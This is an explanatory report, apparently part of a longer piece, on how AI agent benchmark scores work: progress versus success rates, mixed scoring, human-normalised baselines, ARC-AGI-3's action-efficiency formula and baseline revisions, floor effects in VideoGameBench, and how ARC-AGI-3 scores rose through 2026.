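The ten reruns compared a larger and a smaller version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. With keyboard and mouse, the larger one finished more tasks (13.8% against 12.7%) but made slightly less progress (30.4% against 30.9%), and the same happened with named actions. These gaps are too small to show which version plays better.

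### What the best value does to the score

When an agent loses all its lives in GameWorld, the game resets and the agent continues with whatever remains of its 100 actions. It is scored on the best value it reached in any attempt. Ouyang and colleagues chose this so that one early mistake would not determine the score of an otherwise competent run. That is reasonable for a game like *Flappy Bird*, where a single late flap ends the attempt.

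The rule also turns the score into a best of several tries. Suppose an agent gets either 20% or 60% of the way on each attempt, with equal chances. Its average attempt reaches 40%. If it has time for three attempts, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is 7/8, so its expected score is:

7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%

An agent that fails quickly fits more attempts into its 100 actions, so it gains more from the rule than a slow, careful agent does.

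As in TextQuests, the score never falls if the agent later loses ground. This is suitable for measuring how far an agent can get, but anyone who depends on the state the agent leaves behind should ask for the final value. Other game suites differ. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a set of 34 adventure games, counts the milestones an agent has completed when it reaches its step limit.

A run can fail even with a very high progress score. In GameWorld's Minecraft clone, one agent mined 90% of the required resource and then ran out of steps. The remaining 10% was more of the same work, so a longer run might well have finished the task, but in many other tasks the last tenth is different and harder.

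### The same gap in Android programming

Android Bench 2.0 tests coding agents on 30 long programming tasks, such as converting an app from another system or moving it to a new software library. Android Developers, Google's site for people who build Android apps, defines two scores for it, with five runs per task:

- The pass rate is the share of runs with a perfect result, meaning that all functional tests pass, the screens look right and the code breaks none of the task's rules. This is the primary score.
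- The completion rate is the average of a score from 0 to 1 that combines working functions, intact old features, adherence to instructions, and appearance. The author of each task sets the weights. Code that doesn't compile gets zero, and obsolete methods halve the score.

In the snapshot of 17 September 2026 in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), GPT-6 Astra led with a pass rate of 28.0% and a completion rate of 82.2%. By 11 November, Android Developers listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with a much higher pass rate and a lower completion rate. These rows are from the November list:

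| Model and harness | Pass rate | 95% interval | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 40.0% | 24.0–56.0% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 37.3% | 22.0–52.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 28.0% | 13.3–42.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Antigravity SDK | 23.3% | 11.3–36.7% | 83.7% |

Sonnet 5.5 ranks first of 17 by pass rate and ninth by completion rate. The tasks allow a fair comparison with Astra, because the November list has the same 30 tasks and repeats Astra's September result unchanged. But the agents differ in more than the model, since Sonnet ran in Claude Code at a setting labelled "max" and Astra ran in Codex at "high". Such settings may matter a good deal. In October, the leaderboard in Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0* gave Opus 5.5 a pass rate of 32.7%, at a cost of $215 for the full benchmark. Its November entry, labelled "max",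 has a pass rate of 37.3% at $1,150.

Neither ranking is secure. The pass-rate intervals for Sonnet and Astra overlap between 24% and 42%, and their completion rates, which have no published intervals, differ by only 1.3 points. Astra's lead in completion comes entirely from the two tasks that convert whole apps, where it averaged 99% and 83% and Sonnet averaged 21% and 0%. Neither agent finished either task in any of its five runs. On the other 28 tasks, Sonnet's completion rate is about four points higher than Astra's.

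Android Developers replayed the runs and found that models often reach about 80% of a task early and then stall. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84% of one conversion in 94 steps, then took another 121 steps to reach 86%, and never added the statistics screen or the dark theme. In a video playback task, an agent scored 88% although its video kept playing after the user had scrolled past it.

Part of the gap between the two scores is arithmetic. If a task has 50 independent checks and an agent has a 98% chance of passing each one, it has only a 36% chance of passing them all (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build games, shows a similar pattern. Across nine agents, average pass rates on the first level of checks were between 97.7% and 99.6%, but the share of tasks that met every requirement ranged from 14.9% to 55.3%. When progress scores are this close to 100%,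 a difference of one or two points can accompany a large difference in the share of tasks finished.

### Which score suits which decision

Suppose agent A stops 80% of the way through a task on every run. Agent B finishes the task in half its runs and makes no progress in the others.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress score | 80% | 50% |
| Success rate | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of finishing at least once in three independent runs | 0% | 87.5% |

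Someone who wants to hand over the whole task should choose B, especially if failed runs use few resources and are easy to recognise. The success rate is also the right score for judging whether an agent can do a task without human help. A's steady 80% is no evidence that it will ever finish, because the remaining fifth may need an ability A lacks.

A is the better choice if a person will take over, as long as the remaining fifth is quick to do and the first four-fifths are sound. The buyer can't tell either from the progress score alone, and would need to look at what A leaves undone. A developer who wants to improve the agents needs the record of checkpoints, which would show that A has one obstacle and that B is unreliable from the start.

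When agents never finish a task, only the progress score, not the completion rate, can show improvement. Interpreting that score still requires reviewing the gameplay, since an agent may be collecting points without pursuing the goal.

### Giving extra weight to finishing

Some designers combine both kinds of credit in a single number. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) has 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, each divided into checkpoints that carry more points if they matter more to the task. Its score for a task is:

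score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *S*

*S* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The designers wanted to reward partial work while keeping a strong incentive to finish. An agent with nine of ten points scores 45%, and the tenth point raises that to 100%.

Under this rule A scores 40% and B scores 50%, which reverses their order on the progress score. If finishing has weight *w*, A scores 0.8 × (1 − *w*) and B scores 0.5 whatever the weight, so B leads when *w* is above 0.375. TheAgentCompany's choice of 0.5 is a judgement about how much finishing matters, and a different reasonable choice could put A ahead.

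The case for giving finished tasks extra weight is stronger when unfinished or careless work does harm. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks and set the score to zero whenever an agent broke a mandatory requirement. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 when the bank had approved only $43,650. Credit for the correct steps before that payment would be hard to defend. Losing a life in a browser game does no such harm, so designers of game benchmarks have less reason to be this strict.

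Even under this rule, a model with a higher average score can finish fewer tasks. On Bank-World's 25 single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438) but fewer full passes (77 against 84 of 200 attempts). Gemini earned partial credit in 28 attempts and Opus in only 4. The intervals around both averages are wide and overlap.

Strict rules also discard the information that partial credit was meant to supply. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, found that an earlier benchmark's rule, which sets the score to zero if any critical step fails, often gave no credit for meaningful progress. It replaced the rule with a formula that still gives critical steps priority but awards proportional credit.

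A mixed score is also hard to interpret without its parts. On TheAgentCompany's scale, 40% could belong to agent A, or to an agent that finishes 40% of its tasks and earns no checkpoint points on the rest. The success rate distinguishes the two. The best model in the published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a mixed score of 39.3% and a success rate of 30.3%. Its average share of checkpoint points was therefore 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%, nine points higher than its mixed score.

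## Scores measured against human players

A game's own points mean little to someone who has never played it, so many benchmarks scale an agent's result against a person's, with 100% meaning "as good as the human". The score depends on which human the testers chose. The same performance on an Atari game is 1,327% when measured against one person and 46% against another.

### Atari and the games tester

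The best-known scale of this kind comes from DeepMind's 2015 work on Atari games. It compares the agent with random play and with one professional games tester:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random button-pressing scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. The formula subtracts the random score because many games give points for almost any input. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DeepMind's agent 401.2:

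(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 13.27, or 1,327%

The tester had practised each game for about two hours and played without sound. DeepMind called an agent human-level on a game if it reached 75% of this person's score. Critics objected that the tester was weak compared with the best players, and in 2019 Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde proposed using world records as the baseline instead. Measured against the *Breakout* record of 864 points, the same agent scores 399.5 / 862.3, or 46%.

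Both percentages are correct. The agent easily beat someone with two hours of practice but fell well short of the best human play. Neither figure measures how ordinary people play *Breakout*, and a record is a harsh standard because its holder may have practised for years.

Some newer suites compare the agent with a typical player and leave out the random score. *VISTA* (2026), which tests one harness on several suites, follows AI GameStore's rules and divides each game's points by the median person's. Suppose random play earns 20 points, the median person 100 and the agent 40. The agent scores 40% on this scale but 25% on the Atari one, so the score depends on the formula as well as the choice of person.

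### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a percentage

ARC-AGI-3, the suite of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, uses a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which compares how many actions agents and humans take instead of how many points they earn. An action is one turn in which the player sends a command to the game. Reasoning and tool calls don't count, so an agent can think for an hour before a move without lowering its score.

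ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains the current rules in *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. Each level has a human baseline of *h* actions. If the agent finishes the level in *a* actions, then:

level score = min((*h* / *a*)², 1.15)

An unfinished level scores zero. When the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. That last agent solves the level but scores only one percentage point more than an agent that doesn't finish.

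The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to finished levels. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 (capped from 4.00) | 1.15 |
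| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | | 5.34 |

The game score is 5.34 / 15 = 35.6%, although the agent finished four of the five levels. The limit for those four levels is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 66.7%, so it has no effect here. An agent that reached the cap of 1.15 on all four would have a weighted average of 76.7%, which the limit would reduce to 66.7%. The benchmark score is the plain average of all the game scores.

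*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, explains these choices. Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from outweighing short ones. In the game vc33, for example, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. Later levels count for more because the first is a tutorial that an agent may pass by luck. The cap keeps a single exploit from dominating the score. Without it, an agent that found a two-action trick on a 20-action level would score 10,000% for that level.

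The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow level scores of up to 132%. However, the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum, and *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes another ARC-AGI-3 agent, reports that the official scorecards square first and then cap. That is the order to use when recomputing a score. With this order, an agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score.

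#### The limit of five times the baseline

On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. An agent that needs 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 would therefore be stopped at 50 and score zero. The lowest score for a level finished in an official run is (1/5)² = 4%, so a level score of 1% can come only from a run with a looser limit.

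The technical paper calls the effect of this limit negligible because such slow solutions earn so little. That is true for the level where the agent is stopped, but agents must finish the levels in order, so the agent also loses the points from every later level. Suppose an agent needs six times the baseline on level 2 of a five-level game and would then match people on levels 3 to 5. It would score about 87% without the limit, but 6.7% if the run ends at level 2. The limit saves a lot of money on hopeless runs, but it can also give a low score to an agent that learns slowly at first and would do well later.

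### Who set the baseline, and how it changed

ARC Prize first proposed scoring by action efficiency in August 2025, after releasing three preview games online. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that more than 1,200 people had played them, but nobody could be sure that a player's first recorded game was really their first. ARC Prize therefore ran a controlled study at a testing centre in San Francisco.

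The participants were members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skills. The technical paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. They attended 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Nobody explained the games to them. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

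When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players and the cap on a level's score was 100%, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize changed both on 14 April. The baseline became the median player on each level, counting only people who finished that level, and the cap rose to 115%. If an even number of people finished, the baseline is the slower of the middle two.

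ARC Prize had two reasons. First, in at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could put the lowest action count out of reach. One lucky person could therefore set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. Second, under the old cap, an agent that easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100%.

Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 90 actions. The new rule raises the baseline from 24 to 30 actions, so the score of an agent that takes 40 actions rises from (24/40)² = 36% to (30/40)² = 56%.

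ARC Prize says the changes together moved scores by only half a percentage point, for both people and AI. That is plausible for the leading models of the time, which scored below 1% and had few finished levels to rescore, but surprising for people, who finish many levels. ARC Prize does not show the calculation. An agent that finishes most levels slowly could gain much more than half a point.

The new baseline is the same as the old one on levels that only two or three people finished. With three finishers, the second-best is also the median, and with two, the rule takes the slower, who is also second-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which has the most weight, so the "median player" there is based only on those few finishers.

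ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists new versions of 15 public games on the same date as the scoring changes. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which presents another agent for the benchmark, found that the total number of baseline actions was effectively unchanged in only two of them. RHAE scores from before and after 14 April 2026 are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and harness.

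### "Humans score 100%" and an average of 48%

At launch, ARC Prize (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The two human figures can both be true because they measure different things.

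ARC Prize's 100% for human players means that, for every game in the benchmark, at least two people finished all the levels on their first attempt. ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer people finished this way, so the 100% follows from the rule for including games and is not a finding about people. It still shows that no game is broken or needs special training.

ARC Prize's table of results adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 human plays of the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 12 finished sp80 and two of 14 finished bp35. A person who stops early still gets credit for the finished levels, so the average RHAE score can differ from the solve rate.

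An invented example shows how the two numbers fit together. Ten people try a five-level game:

- Four finish it, with scores of 100%, 100%, 80% and 60%.
- Three match the baseline on levels 1 to 3 and then stop, which gives them 40% each.
- Three match the baseline on level 1 and stop there, which gives them 6.7% each.

The total is 340 + 120 + 20 = 480, so the average is 48%. Four people solved the game, twice as many as ARC Prize requires.

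OpenAI gives no method for its estimate, but a published comparison allows a rough check. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compares agents with 340 of the human recordings. It calculates the share of people an agent beat in each game, ranking by levels finished and then by actions, with ties counting as half, and averages the results over the 25 games. An agent with an RHAE score of 50.2% beat 57.6% of the human plays, one with 43.9% beat 52.9%, and one with 38.1% beat 40.2%. Agents with scores in the forties therefore rank near the middle of the human testers, as expected if the average person scored 48%.

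An agent that scores 60% on the public games has probably done better than the average tester, although it looks far below "human level" if people are assumed to score 100%. A score of 100% requires roughly the efficiency of the median finisher on every level of every game. No tester did this, because nobody played all 25 games in a 90-minute session. The 100% standard combines results from different people, and on the hardest levels it includes only the most successful of them.

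Under the new rules, an agent can score 100% without matching or beating the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize said otherwise when it announced them. If an agent reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%, because the extra credit from the early levels makes up the difference.

The average human score of 48% applies only to the public games. The private games used for the official leaderboard are harder for both people and AI, so the average human score on them should be lower. Comparing an agent's official score with the 48% would therefore make the agent look worse relative to people than it is.

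### Should a score depend on efficiency?

ARC Prize's main argument for counting actions is that some agents solve games by trying almost everything. The winner of the 2025 preview competition, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to guess which actions would change the picture. It finished 18 levels but took 255,964 actions, about 14,000 per finished level. A score based only on levels would give it the same credit as someone who worked out the rules after a few dozen moves. Squaring the ratio of human to agent actions increases the penalty, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% instead of 50%.

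Action counts also allow a direct comparison between people and machines, which differ too much in speed and cost for time or money to work well. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it learned to solve the games, but its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that this expectation was wrong. In one run with a harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which a completion score could not have revealed.

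The objection is that an RHAE score doesn't show how much of a game an agent completed. In a five-level game, an agent that matches people on level 1 and gets no further scores 1/15, or 6.7%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes about 3.9 times as many actions as people on each level gets the same score, even though the first agent may have understood nothing beyond the tutorial.

This happens with real agents too. In the preview results, which used a preliminary version of the scoring, an agent called Fluxonian finished five levels and scored 8.04%. Blind Squirrel finished 13 levels, including one whole game, but took about nine times as many actions and scored 6.71%. Which agent was better depends on whether the reader cares more about learning quickly or getting to the end.

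A middling score is also hard to interpret without more detail. In one run on the public games, the agent described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) finished 143 of 183 levels, or 78%, but scored 59.4%. It was mostly quick, taking at most 77% of the baseline actions on half of the levels it finished. It lost points for missing levels late in a game, which carry the most weight, and for solving some levels slowly, but the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

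Because of the caps, RHAE can't rank agents that are all well ahead of people. In Tycho, the system built by Lehmann and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100.00% on the public games in summer 2026, although Opus 5 took 14% fewer actions (6,641 compared with 7,766). The agents that Lehmann and colleagues compared have scores spread between 5% and 100%, so the forum user momom2 went too far in complaining that RHAE comes close to a pass-or-fail measure of matching the best humans.

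The efficiency part of the score probably matters less for current agents than it did for random search. ARC Prize observes that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, so the scores of such agents mostly reflect how many levels they finish. The easiest solution is to ask for the RHAE score, the number of levels finished, and the agent's actions on those levels as a share of the human baseline.

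### Judging a human baseline

A score measured against human players depends partly on who played and whether the baseline includes the people who failed. *Witness* (2026) also reports RHAE for its puzzle suite, but its baseline is the average over successful plays by members of the research team who had not seen the rules. People who work on puzzle games are probably better at them than the public. An agent that plays equally well in both suites, relative to ordinary people, could therefore score lower in *Witness*.

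Human scores also depend on practice and playing time. In GameWorld, an agent that finished 60% of the tasks would beat the novice but not the expert, who had practised, so whether it reached "human level" would depend on which player it was compared with. A time limit can also lower human scores, although it doesn't seem to have stopped most people in the ARC-AGI-3 study. Their unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, well short of the 20 minutes they had. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved, so giving up on a hard one to try another could make sense. The 42% solve rate may therefore reflect people's patience and how they were paid, as well as their ability.

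Instructions affect how people play even when they don't explain the game. ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games but not for using fewer actions. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people playing the same 25 public games after a tutorial on the controls. Participants had to say what they were thinking as they played, with detail more important than speed. The 144 successful recordings average about 950 actions each (136,876 in total), compared with about 685 per game in the official baselines, judging from the totals that Lehmann and colleagues report.

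The comparison is rough because the mix of games differs and a few very long recordings can raise an average. But if people's action counts really were 39% higher, a slow agent's score on a level would nearly double (1.39² ≈ 1.9) without the agent playing any better.

A comparison with human players also depends on which attempts count, for both the agent and the people. ARC Prize uses only first attempts, because a person who replays a game can eventually find the shortest route. DeepMind's Atari tester had two hours of practice, but its agent had trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days. Some ARC-AGI-3 results compare people's first attempts with an agent's better one. For example, the team behind the Schema harness used the newer Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 80. It kept the better result for each game, so its published 98.98% is not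 a first-attempt score.

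## What a score near zero does and does not show

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at ARC-AGI-3's launch in March 2026, scored 0.50% on a scale where 100% represents human play. That score does not mean the model had one two-hundredth of a person's ability or was half a percent of the way to success. Four months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

A score near zero shows that an agent failed almost everywhere under the test's conditions. It can't show how close the failures were to success, because the test is so hard that agents of different abilities all score near zero. Testers call this a floor effect. If ten-year-olds sit a university maths exam, a child who has mastered fractions and a child who can barely add will probably both score zero.

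ARC-AGI-3 still has this floor for weaker models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores, lists six models from July to November 2026 that scored below 3% on it. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles, the same six range from 52.6% (Grok 4.5) to 81.7% (Inkling 2 Small). They clearly differ in some kind of puzzle-solving ability, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by less than three points.

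### Twenty checkpoints in a row

Games are prone to floor effects because an agent usually has to pass one checkpoint before it can try the next. Imagine a game with 20 checkpoints in which a run ends at the first failure, and an agent that passes each checkpoint with the same probability *p*. To reach checkpoint *k* it has to pass *k* times in a row, which has probability *p*ᵏ. On average it gets this far:

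expected progress = (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁰) / 20

| Chance of passing each checkpoint | Expected progress | Chance of finishing the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% |

An agent that passes nine in ten of the checkpoints it reaches can handle nearly any single part of this game, but on average it doesn't get halfway through. The score also rises very unevenly with *p*. Raising *p* from 0.15 to 0.5 adds about four points, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 29.

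In this game, a score of 0.5% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.09. A person with a *p* of 0.99 would score 180 times as much, but would be only 11 times as likely to pass any given checkpoint. Neither ratio is the true ratio of their abilities, and a different number of checkpoints would give different ratios.

Suppose Agent A has a 1% chance of passing the first checkpoint and a 99% chance of passing each later one, while Agent B has a 15% chance of passing each checkpoint.

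- Agent A: 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹) / 20 ≈ 0.9%
- Agent B: (0.15 + 0.15² + … + 0.15²⁰) / 20 ≈ 0.9%

A and B have the same score, but A lacks one skill and B is weak at everything. If somebody helps both agents past the first checkpoint, A's average rises to 91% and B's to 6%. A long series of runs would also tell them apart, because about one in a hundred of A's runs would get nearly to the end, while B would often pass the first checkpoint and then stop. A short series probably wouldn't, because the probability that five runs all score zero is 95% for A and 44% for B.

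*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on two games in ARC Prize's tests before launch. A hand-built harness raised its score to 97.1% on one game (a variant of TR87) but left it at 0.0% on the other (BP35).

Real games differ from this calculation because some checkpoints are harder than others and players can often try again. If an agent with a *p* of 0.5 gets three tries at each checkpoint, its chance of passing each one rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and its expected progress rises from 5% to 33%. The score therefore depends partly on when the tester stops the run.

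### How VideoGameBench's runs ended

VideoGameBench's official rules let an agent restart after losing and keep playing for 20 times the length of the walkthrough. Zhang and colleagues couldn't afford this, so for the runs behind the 0.48% they used stricter rules. They ended a run if the agent did any of the following:

- quit the game or put it in a locked state
- lost all its lives, or lost more than three times in the same place
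- stayed on exactly the same screen for more than 100 steps
- lost without damaging any enemies
- spent $30, or about 2,000 steps, without reaching a new checkpoint

A zero on this benchmark therefore means the agent did not reach the first checkpoint before one of these things happened. Many runs ended quickly. Seventeen of the 35 runs on the public games (five models on seven games each) cost less than a dollar, and Llama 4 Maverick's seven runs cost 92 cents in total.

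This is partly because Llama's tokens were cheap. But costs also varied widely between games for the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used its full $30.00 on *Civilization* and only $0.40 on *Doom II*. If $30 pays for about 2,000 steps, $0.40 pays for about 27. The official time limit for *Doom II* is almost 82 hours.

Most of the rules for ending a run are sensible. The harness kept only the last 20 steps in the model's context, so an agent that had spent 100 steps on one screen had little chance of noticing that it was stuck. Zhang and colleagues enforced the rules by hand, so some runs went on too long, but the extra time changed none of the results. The rules are less fair to an agent that could learn from losing. People often lose all their lives in a new platform game several times before they finish its first level, and they would have scored zero here too.

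### One run, and then five

The published scores come from one run per game. Zhang and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each of three games. It never reached a checkpoint in *Doom II* or *The Incredible Machine*, but it reached the checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land* in four of the five runs.

The one failed run could have changed the ranking, even though the paper concludes that there was little variation. If that run had been the one that counted, Gemini's headline score would have been 0% and GPT-4o would have led the benchmark with 0.09%.

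Five runs leave a wide range of possible success rates. These are 95% intervals, calculated with the exact binomial method:

| Result | Plausible chance of reaching the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 runs | 28% to 99% |
| 0 of 5 runs | 0% to 52% |
| 0 of 1 run | 0% to 97.5% |

An agent with a 52% chance of success on each run would fail five times in a row with a probability of 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. The method rules out any success rate that would make five failures less likely than that, so 52% is the upper limit for zero out of five. Most of the zeros in VideoGameBench come from a single run, so on the numbers alone they rule out almost no success rate. To show that an agent's chance of success is below 5%, a tester would need 72 runs without a success.

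Recordings of play can supplement the scores. A recording of an agent walking into a wall a hundred times is much better evidence of a low success rate than the score of zero from the same run. When an agent scores near zero, a few recordings are usually more informative than another decimal place in the score.

### Using easier tests to locate the failure

When a test is too hard to show differences between agents, an easier test that needs some of the same skills may show them. Zhang and colleagues built three small games for this purpose. In the first, the model clicks on ten markers that appear one at a time. In the second, it drags a marker along a path on each of ten levels. In the third, it uses the arrow keys to get through ten mazes. Each model had 250 actions per game.

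| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking (of 10) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Dragging (of 10) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mazes (of 10) | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| VideoGameBench | 0.09% | 0% | 0.48% | 0% | 0% |

The three models with an overall score of 0% were not equally capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did at least as well as every other model on all three small tests, and much better than Llama on clicking and mazes. It also went from zero in *Kirby's Dream Land* to a score above zero once the game paused for its replies.

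The dragging test results help explain the zeros on *The Incredible Machine*, where the player solves puzzles by dragging ropes, springs and other parts into place. No model completed more than one of the test's ten levels. A model that understood the game's physics perfectly would still have scored zero if it couldn't drag the parts to the right places, so these zeros are not evidence of poor reasoning about physics.

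The results also don't look like one general weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash hit none of the markers but completed six mazes, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only ten levels per test, the one-maze difference between the models means nothing, but the difference between Flash's zero on markers and six on mazes is hard to attribute to chance.

A co-author completed all three games using the same pictures and commands as the models, and people also reached the first checkpoints of *Kirby's Dream Land* and *Doom II* this way, so the interface didn't make the tasks impossible. But the instructions contained mistakes that a person would ignore and a model might not. For the MS-DOS games, four of the seven public ones, the prompt told models to use a red grid on the screen to find coordinates, but there was no grid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this error. The prompt for *Pokémon Crystal* describes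 the opening of an earlier Pokémon game, which has a different home town and different creatures to choose from. Nobody knows how many zeros these mistakes caused, if any, but they are a reason to check the prompt before attributing a zero to the model's lack of ability.

The small tests rule out some causes of a failure but leave several possible. A model that can't drag a marker may be misjudging where the marker is, choosing the wrong endpoint, or using the command incorrectly. Telling these apart would take even simpler tests, such as asking the model for the marker's coordinates without having it move anything.

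### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 offers an unusually quick record of what happened after a set of scores near zero. ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result for it. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, introduced in September, uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. These are scores on the standard harness:

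| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The two November scores come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. The second piece quotes ARC Prize.

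ARC Prize's results table lists standard and Provider Adapter scores in the same column without giving the harness, so they are easy to mix up. GPT-6's 99.95% is a Provider Adapter score, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% is a standard one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many people compared the two when Astra launched, including Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The November entries, 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2, need the same care.

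#### Did the standard harness change?

The published descriptions don't suggest that ARC Prize quietly made the standard harness more helpful, a change that would explain part of the rise in scores. In spring, *ARC-AGI-3* gave the official prompt, which told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, and ARC Prize supplied no tools. In July, OpenAI found that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each action but kept its moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In September, ARC Prize described a harness in which the model chooses what to preserve in its visible notes. All three descriptions fit one design, although they are too general to rule out small edits.

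ARC Prize also changed the scoring on 14 April and put the effect at half a percentage point. That is as large as the best score in March, so small differences between March and May could come from the scoring change. It can't explain a rise to 30%, let alone 79%.

The reasoning setting affects the score much more. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low. That may be a real property of the model or luck, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. ARC Prize's testing policy also limits a run to $10,000, but Astra's standard runs cost between $26,098 and $49,791. If ARC Prize enforced the limit for some models and not for others, the rise in scores over the year would look steeper than it was.

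Scores also depend on which set of games is used. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in July and 7.8% on the semi-private ones used for official scores. That gap is consistent with the launch paper, which describes the private games as harder, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder. Until ARC Prize explains the contradiction, it is safest to compare scores only within one set.

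None of these complications comes close to explaining the whole rise. The September and November models were far better at this task than the March models.

### What the early scores could and could not show

The scores from March accurately showed that the leading models of the time, working through a plain interface with no instructions, no tools and a limit of five times the human number of actions, could not do what members of the public did in a testing centre. Such an agent could not then pick up an unfamiliar game as easily as a person, and a result below 1% was good evidence of that.

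The scores could not show how far off success was. The best score rose by 7.3 points in the 106 days between 25 March and 9 July. At that pace it would have reached 62.7% in September 2028, but it reached that level 55 days after 9 July.

But a score near zero doesn't mean that success is imminent. ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, appeared in 2019. The winner of its first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, language models that answer without a separate reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Low scores lasted for years on one test and for months on another, and it wasn't possible to predict from the scores alone which test would take longer.

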